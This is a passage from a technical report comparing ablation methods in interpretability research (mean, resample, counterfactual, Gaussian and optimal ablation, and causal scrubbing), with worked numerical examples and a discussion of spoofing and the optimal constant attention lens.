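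The remaining objection is that averaging removes variation that the model may depend on. Suppose a component outputs 1 or −1 equally often, and a later layer uses only the square of this number. The square is always 1, so the component gives the later layer no information about the input. Mean ablation would still disturb the later layer, because it replaces the output with 0 and so changes the square to 0. Substituting either of the component's real outputs would have no effect. Gao and colleagues address this objection with a separate experiment, in which they ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact. Performance fell severely, which they say reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. The result is good evidence that the model needs the circuit, but it does not show what the lost variation did in the other units.

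Gao and colleagues do not claim that their circuits would pass causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing requires, among other things, that every unit outside the circuit can take any value it had on the pretraining data without affecting performance. Mean ablation tests only one value for each unit, and in their early results the full requirement was much harder to meet. They think some variant of causal scrubbing will ultimately be necessary for full confidence in a circuit.

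Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation finds more complete circuits than activation patching, by which they mean inserting activations from a paired prompt. In one of their tasks, a program creates a variable as either a set or a string, and the model must later continue the variable's name with ".add" or "+=". The model needs the name to find where the program created the variable. Both prompts in a pair use the same name, so patched activations still carry it, and the circuit can perform just as well without the parts of the network that copy the name. An average over the pretraining data does not carry the name, so the circuit has to include those parts. In early experiments, they found that good scores were substantially easier to get with patching, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. They give no figures for this comparison.

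The example supports their choice of reference set more than it supports averaging. Substituting activations from unrelated code would also remove the variable's name, and averaging over prompts that all used the same name would keep it, as patching does.

### Circuits made of single neurons

Mean ablation remains in use in 2026, including for circuits made of individual MLP neurons rather than whole heads and blocks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched for such circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They set everything outside the circuit to its average over a dataset and calculated

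faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(∅)) / (m(full model) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, and m(∅) is its value when every node is at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference. With a gradient-based method for ranking the neurons, about 200 of them were enough for near-perfect faithfulness. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two separate nodes.

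Subtracting m(∅) partly corrects for a reference set that contains the answer. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, a circuit has 3 and the fully ablated model has 0, so the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. If every reference sentence had a plural subject, the averages would favour "are", and on plural test sentences the fully ablated model might reach 2 and the circuit 3.5. The circuit's raw logit difference is now higher, but its faithfulness is still (3.5 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.75. The correction is exact here only because the plural averages halve the gap to the full model for both the circuit and the fully ablated model, which may not happen in a real network.

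The score also depends on which components are replaced in the fully ablated model. Naganna and colleagues use a similar formula, but their m is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit. When they test a circuit in Llama-3-8B, they replace only the MLP neurons outside the circuit from layer 16 onwards, leaving every attention head and all the earlier neurons intact. For the fully ablated model, they replace all the attention heads and all the MLP neurons. The circuit's score therefore includes whatever the intact heads and earlier neurons contribute, so even a circuit with no neurons could score above zero.

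## Resample and counterfactual ablation

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with one that the same component produced on another input, called the donor. The ablated model computes

M_A(x, A(x′)), where x′ is a random input from the same set as x.

The experiment has five steps:

1. Run the intact model on a test prompt x and record its output M(x).
2. Draw a donor x′ at random, run the intact model on it and store A(x′).
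3. Run the model on x again with A(x′) in place of A(x).
4. Measure the loss between this output and M(x).
5. Repeat with other prompts and donors, and average the losses.

The result estimates

Δ = the average, over independent inputs X and X′, of L(M_A(X, A(X′)), M(X)).

Working in batches takes less compute. The researcher runs 64 prompts once, stores the component's 64 activations, shuffles them, and runs the prompts again with the shuffled activations in place of the originals, so that each activation is used once.

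The ablation is total only if a prompt is sometimes its own donor. If the researcher rules this out, the replacement carries some information about the current input, since that input cannot be the donor. This hardly matters with thousands of prompts, but with only two, as in the classifier described earlier, the donor would always be the other input and the average loss would double.

Papers use these names inconsistently. Miller and colleagues use "resample ablation" interchangeably with "activation patching", and their donors are often prompts built to resemble the original. In this report, resample ablation uses a random donor and counterfactual ablation uses a matched one.

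### Prompts of different lengths

A component produces one activation per token, so a 12-token donor prompt has no activations for the last five positions of a 17-token prompt. The simplest fix is to use only donors of the same length. The replacement activations then still carry information about the prompt's length, so the ablation is slightly incomplete.

With ordinary running text, any longer donor works. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones in these models, so the first 17 activations are the same whether or not the text continues. Aligning prompts from the start works badly when the answer comes at the end of the prompt, because the last position then receives an activation from the middle of the donor's sentence. Aligning them from the end, as Naganna and colleagues do with their averages, gives the last position the donor's final activation. But that activation may still contain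 some information about its old position, and a donor shorter than the prompt leaves the first positions without replacements.

A researcher can also draw a separate donor prompt for each position, using only prompts long enough to include that position. The inserted activations then come from several texts.

### One donor or several

A researcher who ablates many components together, such as every head outside a circuit, can likewise take all the replacements from one donor or use a separate donor for each component.

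When the replacement activations for several components all come from one donor prompt, they are consistent with one another. Suppose two heads both signal which name occurs twice, and a later neuron is active only when their signals differ, which never happens in the intact network. Using the same donor for both heads keeps the neuron inactive. If each head's donor is instead drawn independently, from prompts of which half repeat the first name and half the second, the signals differ half the time, which can activate the neuron.

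Separate donors can also make a circuit look better, because their errors partly cancel. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a lead of 5 in the logits, and each of ten heads outside it adds 1 to this lead or subtracts 1, depending on the donor. If all ten heads agree on any given input, a shared donor adds or subtracts 10, and the model is wrong half the time. With separate donors, the model is wrong only when at least eight of the ten heads subtract, which happens in about 5 percent of runs.

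Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which introduced the test of explanations described above, takes a middle course. All the unimportant inputs to a given node share one random donor, and those of another node share a different one. If every component had its own donor, the result would depend on how the researcher drew the graph. An attention layer drawn as one node would get one donor, but the same layer drawn as 12 heads would get 12.

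The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* treats shared and separate donors as tests of slightly different claims. Separate donors allow more combinations of activations, so they test a stronger claim. The appendix adds that the inputs should keep some of their usual correlations, but it leaves open which ones matter.

### The case for real activations

Calling a component irrelevant to a task can reasonably mean that later layers don't rely on which input produced which output, though they may still rely on the outputs having their usual range of values. People can't mean that nothing ever uses the output, because then replacing it with enormous numbers would have no effect. Redwood Research points out that doing so would destroy the model's behaviour in practice.

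Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. Over many draws, the inserted activations have the same distribution as the component's normal ones, but they are no longer connected to the current input. If that connection is irrelevant to the model's performance, the replacement should leave performance unchanged.

Causal scrubbing extends the idea to components that do matter. It tests an explanation of what each component represents, and that explanation determines which inputs a component's replacement value may come from. Suppose the input is a list of numbers and, according to the explanation, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3. On a list that starts with 5, A may take its value from a list that starts with 8, but not from one that starts with 2. A component considered unimportant under the explanation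 may take its value from any list. The algorithm works back from the output, makes these swaps throughout the network in a single run, and compares the average loss with the intact model's.

Redwood Research applied this demanding test to a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They scored explanations from 0 percent, the loss with randomly shuffled labels, to 100 percent, the intact model's loss. Two partial explanations scored 88 and 84 percent, and the full one, which combined activations from up to 51 inputs, scored 72 percent. For induction heads in a two-layer model, a simple version of the standard account scored only 35 percent. A more detailed version, which among other changes let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, scored 86 percent. One of the test's developers commented some months later that it was unclear what such percentages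 mean.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* illustrates the case against ablating with constants, using a three-module model trained with dropout. The model normally uses modules 1 and 2, but if dropout removes module 2, module 3 replaces it and the model does almost as well. Suppose module 2's average output is zero. Zero and mean ablation then both activate module 3, so module 2 appears unimportant. If module 2's output is instead replaced with its output on a random donor input, module 3 stays off because module 2 still seems to be working. The model then uses the wrong signal and its performance drops.

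The paper presents this as a reason to prefer resampling, since module 2 does contribute in normal operation. But by Li and Janson's standard, the same example favours the constant, because the model can do almost as well without module 2. The extra loss under resampling comes from the false signal. Resampling is therefore a good test of whether the model uses a component's information, but a poor measure of how much the model needs the component.

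The average score can also stay the same when the model's behavior has changed. Causal scrubbing usually scores the model against the correct answers, so improvements on some inputs can offset damage on others. In a comment on the appendix, a reader gives the example of a model whose output changes from sin x to cos x on data where the right answer is always 0. The average squared error is the same, even though the function is different. Scoring the ablated model against the intact one, as in Δ, would reveal the change.

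### What the wrong donor costs

The drawback of using real activations is spoofing, because most donors carry information about the wrong input. Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are", and each is correct for half of the prompts. One head adds 2 to the logit difference in favour of the right verb and the rest of the model adds 1, so the intact model has a logit difference of 3 and gives the right verb a probability of 95 percent.

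The head's average contribution is zero, since it favours each verb equally often. Mean ablation leaves a logit difference of 1 and a probability of 73 percent for the right verb, so the model is still right on every prompt. Under resampling, a donor prompt that needs the same verb changes nothing, but one that needs the other verb changes the head's contribution to −2, which leaves a logit difference of −1 and a probability of 27 percent. The model is therefore wrong half the time, even though the remaining components had enough information to be right every time.

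A random donor is less likely to have the same correct answer as the current prompt when there are more possible answers. If a head copies one of 100 equally common names, 99 percent of donors supply a wrong name. Most of these names do not appear in the current prompt, so the damage can show up in the KL divergence but not in the logit difference.

### Averaging before or after the network

Researchers disagree about whether mean ablation is anything more than a cheap approximation to resampling. With one donor per prompt the two cost about the same, since both only write a stored value into the network. The expensive procedure is to run each prompt with every possible donor and average the model's outputs:

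the average, over X′, of M_A(x, A(X′)).

Mean ablation moves the average inside the network:

M_A(x, the average of A(X′)).

Some researchers regard mean ablation and resampling from a single donor as two ways to estimate the average over many donors with less compute. Others object that the two methods behave differently, because a single donor pulls the output towards one particular wrong answer, while the mean combines many answers.

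The choice between "is" and "are" shows how far the results can diverge.

| Procedure | Probability of the right verb | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Average the activations, then run the network | 73% | 0.17 |
| Run the network with every donor, then average the outputs | 61% | 0.32 |
| Run the network with one donor at a time, then average the losses | 95% or 27% | 0.54 |

The average logit difference is 1 in all three cases, because the head's output simply adds to it. The results diverge only when the softmax turns logits into probabilities. In general, it makes no difference whether one averages before or after a linear computation. For a smooth nonlinear function f of a single number a with average μ,

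the average of f(a) ≈ f(μ) + ½ · f″(μ) · (the variance of a),

so the gap grows with the curvature of f and with how much the activation varies. Layers that respond only above a threshold can produce a much larger gap.

The last two rows differ because the KL divergence penalises confident errors heavily. Averaging the outputs and then measuring the KL divergence never gives a higher value than measuring it for each output and then averaging. With this measure, a run over 1,000 prompts with one donor each gives a fair estimate of the average loss, but not of the loss of the averaged output, which needs many donors for every prompt. Using one donor per prompt is therefore a way to estimate the loss of the averaged output with less compute when the measure is the logit difference, but not when it is the KL divergence.

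In this example, mean ablation also gives a better prediction than the average over donors that it is supposed to approximate, because it leaves the other components' evidence intact, while half of the donors counteract it. This does not always happen. When two neurons each respond to one of a head's two usual outputs, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 0.8, the mean activates neither neuron, while every donor activates exactly one. Mean ablation is better understood as a different intervention from resampling, which gives the same result when the rest of the network and the measure are both linear.

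### Gaussian replacement

Another option is to draw the replacement from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same mean and variance as the real activations. For each number in the activation,

a = μ + σ · ε,

where σ is the standard deviation of that number over the reference inputs and ε is a fresh draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The replacement does not depend on the current input, so the ablation is total.

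Resample ablation differs from adding Gaussian noise to the original activation, which leaves the original value in the sum. Redwood Research objects that such noise can take the model off-distribution, and that it may have no effect if it is small compared with the activation. If a neuron outputs 50 or −50 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, later layers can still recover the sign. Matching the variance and discarding the original value prevents later layers from doing so.

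Unlike the mean, which is too short, a matched Gaussian has the right average squared length. It also has the right average and spread, but it loses almost everything else. For the earlier head that outputs (1, 0) or (0, 1), with the two neurons' thresholds at 0.8, independent Gaussian draws for the two numbers activate exactly one neuron in about 40 percent of runs, neither in 53 percent and both in 8 percent.

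A researcher can also match the covariance, which records how the numbers vary together. In this example the two numbers then always add up to 1, so the two neurons are never active at once, but in 45 percent of runs neither is active. Matching the covariance also takes more data, because a head's 64-number mixture has 2,080 separate variances and covariances to estimate, and the 768-number stream has 295,296.

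A Gaussian fits sparse activations worst. The ReLU neuron described earlier, which outputs 0 on 95 percent of inputs and 2 on the rest, has a mean output of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.44. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation reaches 2 in fewer than one draw in 100,000 and is negative 41 percent of the time, although the neuron's output is never negative.

Gaussian draws also lose the relations between token positions and between components, unless the researcher models all of them jointly. A Gaussian draw seldom reproduces the activation for one specific wrong input, so it tends to cause less of the spoofing in which the network processes the input as a different one. It tends to cause more of the spoofing in which the network receives a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

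### Matched donors

Counterfactual ablation keeps real activations but chooses the donor to fit the prompt. Li and Janson write the ablated model as

M_A(x, A(π(x))),

where π turns a prompt into one that keeps most of its features but lacks the information under study. For IOI, π(x) is an ABC version of the prompt.

A random donor differs from the current prompt in many ways that are irrelevant to the question being studied. It may mention a school where the prompt mentions a store, or have a verb where the prompt has a name. The ablated component then carries information about the donor, while every other component carries information about the prompt. A matched donor usually has the same tokens as the prompt at all but a few positions, so the replacement is consistent with the remaining components in almost every respect. Li and Janson consider this the main reason the method is so widely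 used. They think it may be the best of the earlier methods for measuring the effect of deletion when a good match exists.

Some false information remains, since a head that copies names may still supply "Gary" from the donor. The amount also depends on whether the donor is neutral or has a different answer. If no name repeats in the donor, the output of a head that detects repetition indicates that no name is repeated. If the donor repeats the other name, the output indicates the wrong name, so the ablation adds evidence against the right answer as well as removing evidence for it.

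Counterfactual ablation is partial because the donor is matched to x, so it removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. Suppose a model must choose among "is", "are", "was" and "were", and the matched donor for "Yesterday the parents" is "Yesterday the parent". A head that carries the tense produces the same output on both prompts, so replacing its output has no effect, even if the model could not choose between "are" and "were" without the head. This ablation is useful for studying only how the model tells singular from plural, but it underestimates the head's importance for the whole task.

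In an extreme case, the choice of donor can give the model the answer. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a model that is asked for the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model cannot compute. A right guess earns 2 points in easy mode and 10 in hard mode, while a wrong guess loses 1 point in easy mode and 20 in hard mode. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The model guesses in easy mode and says "I don't know" in hard mode, which earns 0.25 points on average if the two modes are equally common.

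Now suppose a researcher tests the false explanation that the model can find the answer in hard mode. Causal scrubbing then pairs each hard prompt with a donor prompt that has the same answer under this explanation. Half of these donors are easy prompts on which the model happened to guess that answer. Copying the model's output from them makes the model right on half of the hard prompts and raises its average score to about 2.6 points. The higher score comes from the researcher using the right answer to choose the donors, not from any ability of the model to work with hashes.

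### Behaviours without a natural match

Li and Janson observe that studies have so far focused on toy tasks where matched prompts are fairly easy to construct. Each new task needs its own way of withholding the relevant information, and designing one takes ingenuity and subjective judgement. For some behaviours, a good match may be impossible.

Counterfactual prompts are especially difficult to write for general abilities. In-context learning can draw on anything in the preceding text, so there is no single detail to change. Testing whether a model uses the formal tone of a letter would mean rewriting most of the words, and the tokens would no longer line up with those in the original.

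Searching existing text for matching donors often fails too. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at tokens 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at tokens 13, 46 and 234. The web probably contains only one such text. Writing the donors can help if someone knows how to produce texts with the required property.

Standard causal scrubbing is also hard to apply when a component represents a quantity such as a proportion, because few other inputs will have exactly the same value and the method does not allow approximate matches. Redwood Research experimented with a generalised version that gives different swaps different probabilities, but reported unresolved conceptual problems with it.

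If two features always occur together in the data, every donor input that changes one also changes the other, so swapping activations cannot show which feature the component represents.

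## Optimal ablation

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with whichever constant does the least damage. With the other methods, the experimenter fixes the replacement in advance, as zero, an average or a real activation, and then measures the damage. Li and Janson derive optimal ablation from the question of how well the model could have performed on the task, at best, without the component.

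Each part of that question narrows the choice. "The model" means this network with its existing weights, so only the component's value may change. Statisticians who study variable importance often ask instead how well the best possible predictor could do without a variable, which they can answer by training new predictors. "Without the component" means the ablation must be total. "At best" means choosing the total ablation with the lowest loss, which Li and Janson take as the best measure of how much the removal hurts performance.

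In symbols, let g(a) be the expected loss when the component always outputs a:

g(a) = the average, over inputs X from the task, of L(M_A(X, a), M(X)).

The optimal constant a* is the value of a that minimises g(a), and the ablation loss gap is Δ_opt = g(a*). If the activation is a vector of 64 numbers, the search covers every such vector, including those the component never outputs.

### Why no total ablation has a smaller loss gap

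The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that a total ablation replaces the component's activation with a random value R. A fixed value such as zero or the mean is a special case, and for resample ablation R is the activation on a random donor. The loss gap is

Δ = the average, over X and R, of L(M_A(X, R), M(X)).

Now sort the runs into groups by the value inserted. R is independent of X, so the inputs in each group have the same distribution as the inputs in the task as a whole. The average loss in the group with R = r is therefore g(r), and the overall loss gap is

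Δ = the average of g(R) over R.

An average cannot be smaller than the smallest value in it, and the smallest value of g is g(a*), so Δ is at least Δ_opt. This means a random replacement can never do better than the best constant, so it is enough to consider only constants.

The proof does not hold for partial ablations. Under counterfactual ablation, the prompts that receive a given activation tend to resemble the prompt that produced it, so their average loss need not equal g(r). A partial ablation can therefore do less damage than the optimal constant, and in the extreme case it inserts A(x) itself and does no damage.

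The proof also assumes that the researcher scores each run separately. Suppose a component outputs 1 or 3 equally often, and the network outputs 0 if this number is below 2 and 1 otherwise. Replacing the component with any constant makes the output wrong by 1 on half of the inputs, so the expected squared error is 0.5. Running the network with every donor and averaging the outputs before scoring gives 0.5 on every input, which lowers the squared error to 0.25. No single constant can produce that output, so the proof does not cover this case.

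### A worked example

In a made-up example, a component outputs 2 with probability 3/4 and 6 with probability 1/4. The rest of the network squares this number, so the intact network outputs 4 or 36. The loss is the squared difference between the ablated and intact outputs.

Zero ablation makes the output 0 on every input, so its expected loss is

(3/4) · (0 − 4)² + (1/4) · (0 − 36)² = 12 + 324 = 336.

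The same calculation gives the other losses.

| Replacement | Value inserted | Output | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 336 |
| Mean | 3 | 9 | 201 |
| Resampling | 2 or 6 | 4 or 36 | 384 |
| Optimal constant | √12, about 3.46 | 12 | 192 |

To see where √12 comes from, write f(a) for the output when the component's value is a, and F for the intact output, which varies with the input. Let E F be the average of F, here (3/4) · 4 + (1/4) · 36 = 12. The error splits into two parts:

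f(a) − F = (f(a) − E F) + (E F − F).

When we square this and average over inputs, the cross term disappears, because f(a) − E F is a fixed number and E F − F averages to zero. What remains is

loss(a) = Var F + (f(a) − E F)².

The variance of F is (3/4) · 8² + (1/4) · 24² = 192. No constant can reduce this part, since it comes from not knowing which of the two outputs is right. The other part depends on the constant, and is 144 for zero, 9 for the mean and 0 for any value whose square is 12. Both √12 and −√12 are optimal, so the optimal constant may not be unique, although Δ_opt always is.

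Resampling draws a from the component's real outputs, so (f(a) − E F)² averages to the variance of F, and the expected loss is 2 · Var F = 384. This factor of two appears whenever the output depends only on the ablated component and the loss is squared error. The proof's averaging argument gives the same figure. Always inserting 2 gives a loss of 256 and always inserting 6 gives 768, so the expected loss under resampling is (3/4) · 256 + (1/4) · 768 = 384.

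Peak ablation would insert 2, giving a loss of 256. A Gaussian with the component's mean of 3 and variance of 3 would give a loss of 318. Its square has the correct average, 12, but its randomness adds 126 to the loss.

Zero ablation does less damage than resampling here only because of the particular numbers. If the component output 12 or 16 instead of 2 or 6, the damage would be 4,704 with resampling and 31,936 with zero ablation.

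### When the mean is the optimal constant

The mean falls short in this example because squaring is nonlinear. Suppose instead that the rest of the network is linear in the component's value:

M_A(x, a) = W(x) · a + b(x).

Suppose a network's output is W(x) · A(x) + b(x), where A(x) is the component's output and W(x) and b(x) depend on the other components. Replacing A(x) with a constant a changes the network's output by W(x) · (a − A(x)). If W(X) is independent of A(X) and the loss is squared error, the expected loss is smallest when a is the mean of A(X). For this reason, Li and Janson describe optimal ablation as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear networks.

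The independence condition matters. Suppose the component again outputs 2 or 6 with the same probabilities, and the rest of the network multiplies the 2 by 1 and the 6 by 3. Errors on the inputs with a 6 now count nine times as much after squaring. The optimal constant is a weighted average,

a* = ((3/4) · 1 · 2 + (1/4) · 9 · 6) / ((3/4) · 1 + (1/4) · 9) = 15/3 = 5,

and it costs 9, while the mean of 3 costs 21. A similar dependence can arise in a transformer when a later head attends more strongly to a position on exactly those prompts where the component's output there is large.

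The mean can also be optimal in a nonlinear case. In the earlier example of choosing between "is" and "are", the softmax is nonlinear, but the prompts that need each verb are mirror images. Any constant that favours one verb raises the loss on half of the prompts by more than it lowers it on the other half. The best constant is therefore 0, which is also the mean.

### Training the constant

There is no formula for a* in a real network, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent. The network's weights stay frozen and only the constant changes:

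1. Set a to the component's mean activation on the task.
2. Run the intact model on a small batch of prompts and record its predictions.
3. Run the same prompts with a in place of the component's activation.
4. Compute the average KL divergence between the two sets of predictions and its gradient with respect to a.
5. Move a a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat with a new batch.

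In the worked example, the gradient of the loss is 4a(a² − 12). At the mean, a = 3, this is −36, so a step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves a to 3.36. The next two steps take it to about 3.455 and 3.464, which agrees with √12 to three decimal places. A search that started at a = 0 would never move, because the gradient there is 0, even though the loss of 336 is far from the minimum.

For experiments on single components, Li and Janson fit a constant for each token position and pool the late positions, as they do with averages. For circuits, they use the same constant for a component at every position after the padding token, so they don't need to align prompts with each other, which counterfactual ablation requires.

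For an attention head, they fit the constant in the space of the head's 64-number mixture rather than in the 768-number residual stream. This cuts the number of values to fit by a factor of 12. It also confines the constant's effect to the 64-dimensional part of the stream that the head's output matrix can reach, whereas a constant fitted in the full stream could also change the other 704 dimensions. One constant for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks makes 18,432 numbers in total.

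Gradient descent may stop short of the minimum or settle in a local one. If it returns some constant â instead of a*, then g(â) is at least Δ_opt, so the measured gap is an upper bound on the true one. This holds only if the researcher estimates g(â) on prompts not used in training. An estimate from the training prompts tends to be too low, because the constant can fit their peculiarities. In the worked example, a sample of ten inputs consists entirely of 2s about 6 percent of the time. Training on such a sample would give a = 2 with a loss of zero, but the true expected loss of that constant is 256.

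### The settings in a later benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use optimal ablation as one of the baselines for finding circuits in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. They also start the constant at the task mean, then train it for at most 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 20 prompts. They compute the loss on separate validation data every 50 steps, and if it has not improved for 150 steps, they stop and keep the best constant so far. Li and Janson's circuit evaluations run for 10,000 batches at a learning rate of 0.002.

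The validation step matters when a task has few training prompts. The benchmark's colour questions, such as what colour a banana is, have only 110. An activation vector in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, so a constant trained on so few prompts could easily overfit them.

Mueller and colleagues also use a different loss. They minimise the cross-entropy on the task's text, which measures how well the ablated model predicts the right answer, whereas Li and Janson minimise the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. Under cross-entropy, a constant can improve on the intact model. Suppose that the model correctly prefers "John" but gives it a probability of only 49 percent, as GPT-2 small does on average in IOI. A constant that makes the model more confident that a name comes next could raise this probability, which would lower the cross-entropy but increase the KL divergence. The benchmark's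 constants are therefore not a* as Li and Janson define it.

The method's main practical drawback is that it needs a separate training run for every component and task. Mueller and colleagues report that this becomes intractable as models grow. They leave out any method that takes more than a week to run, and give results with optimal constants for GPT-2 small and the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, but not for Gemma-2 2B or Llama-3.1 8B.

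### Testing what a component represents

If Δ_opt is close to zero, one constant can replace the component on every input, so the component's information is not needed for the task. Li and Janson propose extending the method to test more specific claims.

One such claim is that part of the activation contains all the relevant information. To test it, the researcher keeps that part and replaces the rest with an optimal constant. For example, the earlier head outputs (5, 1) or (5, −1). If the researcher keeps the second number and fits a constant for the first, the constant is 5 and the loss is zero, which confirms that the first number carries no information.

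Another claim is that the component sorts inputs into a few classes, and that later layers use only the class. To test it, the researcher fits k constants a₁ to a_k and lets each input use the one that gives it the lowest loss:

Δ_k = the minimum, over a₁ to a_k, of the average over X of the lowest loss among the k constants.

In the worked example, the constants 2 and 6 reduce the loss from 192 to zero. If a few constants do almost as well as thousands of different activations, we can regard the activations as variations on a few prototypes.

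This ablation is no longer total, since the choice among the constants carries information about the input. The choice can also reveal the correct answer, because the constant is chosen to minimise the loss, which Li and Janson's formula measures against the correct labels. Suppose a component always outputs 0, and the model can only guess between two answers. If we allow two constants, each strongly favouring a different answer, then picking the better one for every prompt makes the model right every time. The component would appear to classify the inputs perfectly, although it does nothing. Measuring the loss against the intact model's predictions avoids the problem in this case, because the intact model gives each answer a probability of 50 percent, and the single constant 0 already reproduces that.

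### The optimal constant attention lens

Li and Janson also use fitted constants to read predictions from an intermediate layer, as an alternative to the tuned lens, the trained linear map described earlier. Their optimal constant attention (OCA) lens keeps the later MLP blocks and replaces only the outputs of the later attention layers with constants.

At the last token, let s be the stream after layer i. For each later layer k, the lens computes

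u = s + c_k, and then the new s = u + MLP_k(u),

where c_k is a trained constant that takes the place of the attention layer's output. After the last layer, the model's normal unembedding turns s into a prediction. Only attention can bring information from other positions, so the lens tests whether the last token's stream already has the information it needs after layer i. The later MLP blocks can still convert that information into a form the unembedding can use.

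The OCA lens has far fewer parameters to train than the tuned lens. To read a prediction after layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the OCA lens needs six constants of 768 parameters each, or 4,608 in total. The tuned lens needs a linear map of the residual stream with a bias, which has 590,592 parameters.

In GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, the OCA lens's loss drops below 0.01 around layer 35. The tuned lens does not get that low even at the last layer. Training may explain some of this difference, because a linear map has little left to translate near the end of the network. But the OCA lens's advantage at earlier layers suggests that the MLP blocks translate in a way that no linear map can match.

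A lens can have a low loss without using the stream as the model does. Suppose the stream after layer 20 indicates that a text is about France, and attention in layer 30 then usually fetches "Paris" from an earlier sentence. A tuned lens can learn to predict "Paris" from the topic alone. Removing the topic from the stream would then change the lens's prediction, while the model might still find "Paris" by attention. To test for this, Li and Janson changed the stream in five ways and compared the effects on each lens with the effects on the model. They measured whether the same changes had large effects on both, and whether the logits moved in similar directions. The OCA lens did better on both measures at every layer, for all five kinds of change. This is partly expected, because the OCA lens contains the model's own MLP blocks.

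Li and Janson also tested the lenses on prompts with ten worked examples followed by a question. When the examples contain wrong answers, a model may work out the right answer in its middle layers and then switch to a wrong one to match the examples, so an intermediate prediction can be more accurate than the final output. They measured this gain on 15 text classification datasets as the accuracy at the best layer minus the accuracy of the model's output. The OCA lens gave a larger gain than the tuned lens on 11 datasets with wrong examples and on 12 with correct ones. On a dataset of Wikipedia topics with wrong examples, the gain was 28.8 percentage points with the OCA lens and 19.2 with the tuned lens.

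### Learned biases in pruning

Replacing a component with a trained constant predates optimal ablation. Some pruning methods rescale the output of each block to

γ · A(X) + β,

and penalise γ so that it shrinks towards zero. When γ reaches zero, the block outputs the constant β, which training has chosen to keep the pruned model's loss low. As Li and Janson acknowledge, the procedure resembles theirs, but its purpose is to make a network smaller, not to measure what a component contributes. In pruning, the other weights usually change too, so the remaining network can learn to do without the block.

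The resemblance does give Δ_opt a practical meaning. If one constant replaces a head at every position, an engineer can delete the head and add the constant, multiplied by the head's output matrix, to the layer's bias. Except at the padding token, the smaller network computes the same output as the ablated one. Δ_opt therefore measures how much the loss rises when the head is deleted and the bias can be changed to compensate, whereas zero ablation measures the rise when the bias is left as it was.

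Other methods learn replacements for masked words in the input. One trains a separate replacement for each text, so the replacement can carry information about the words it replaces. Another uses the same replacement for every text, but a second model uses each word's representation to decide whether to mask it, so the decision itself carries information. Li and Janson note that neither method is a total ablation.

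### Is the excess loss all spoofing?

Optimal ablation removes the same information as any other total ablation, so Li and Janson attribute the whole difference between Δ_opt and the other ablation's Δ to spoofing. This difference is usually large. On IOI, the median component's Δ_opt is a third of its Δ under mean ablation.

The argument assumes that a constant can only do harm, so that a lower loss must mean less harm. But a constant can also change how the network uses its other components. Suppose that a model chooses between two answers. Component A outputs (1, 0) if the first answer is right and (−1, 0) if the second is. Component B outputs 1 or −1 in the same way. The first answer's lead in the logits is

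3 · a₁ + 6 · max(0, B + a₂ − 5),

where a₁ and a₂ are A's two numbers. In the intact model a₂ is always 0, so the second term is 0 too. The model gets the answer entirely from A and gives it a probability of 95 percent.

If the two answers are equally common, A's mean is (0, 0). Mean ablation then gives each answer a probability of 50 percent, which Li and Janson consider the sensible output when information is missing. The excess loss is a KL divergence of about 0.50, all of it from deletion. With the constant (−1, 5) instead, the second term becomes 6 when B is 1 and 0 when B is −1, so the lead is 3 or −3, as in the intact model, and Δ_opt is zero. This constant lowers the loss by opening a route from B to the output that the intact model never uses.

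The excess can also be too small. Take the earlier classifier, which gives the right label 99 percent probability, and suppose that its later layers treat any value of A below 2 as one input and any other value as the other. No value represents uncertainty, so every constant makes the classifier right on one input and wrong on the other, with an expected loss of about 2.25. Resampling has the same expected loss, so its excess over the optimal constant is zero. An even split between the labels would give a loss of only 0.64, so the remaining 1.6 or so is spoofing. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method cannot remove spoofing in such cases, because a component that always conveys strong, exact information may have no value that represents uncertainty between inputs.

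The circuit results are better evidence that spoofing is common. Counterfactual ablation leaves more information in place than optimal ablation, so its deletion effect should be no larger. Deletion therefore cannot explain why its loss was higher. Some of the difference could also come from constants that open unused routes, and comparing losses alone cannot separate this from spoofing.

### Unused mechanisms and fitted answers

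Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, especially if several routes lead to the same answer. They think this is unlikely when the task is complex enough, since keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. But Wang and colleagues reported backup name movers in GPT-2 small, which suggests that the model has a spare route for IOI.

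How serious the objection is depends on what we want to know. In the example above, optimal ablation correctly shows that the model could do perfectly without A, because B has the information and the existing weights can use it. But that result is misleading if we want to know whether the model uses A. Mueller and colleagues mention that several studies favour activations from other inputs because a component then takes only values it would actually have. In the example, inserting A's real outputs would never open the route from B, since their second number is always 0.

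A related worry is that training many constants amounts to fine-tuning the model for the task. Li and Janson reply that constants can only reduce the computation available to the network. To test the worry, they drew random circuits of 400 to 500 connections in GPT-2 small and replaced everything else with fitted constants. The loss on IOI averaged 2.72, about 100 standard deviations above the 0.18 of a circuit found by a search. On the task of completing a year, the losses were 0.90 and 0.03. They trained the constants for only 200 batches in this test, but a smaller one suggested that more training would not help the random circuits much.

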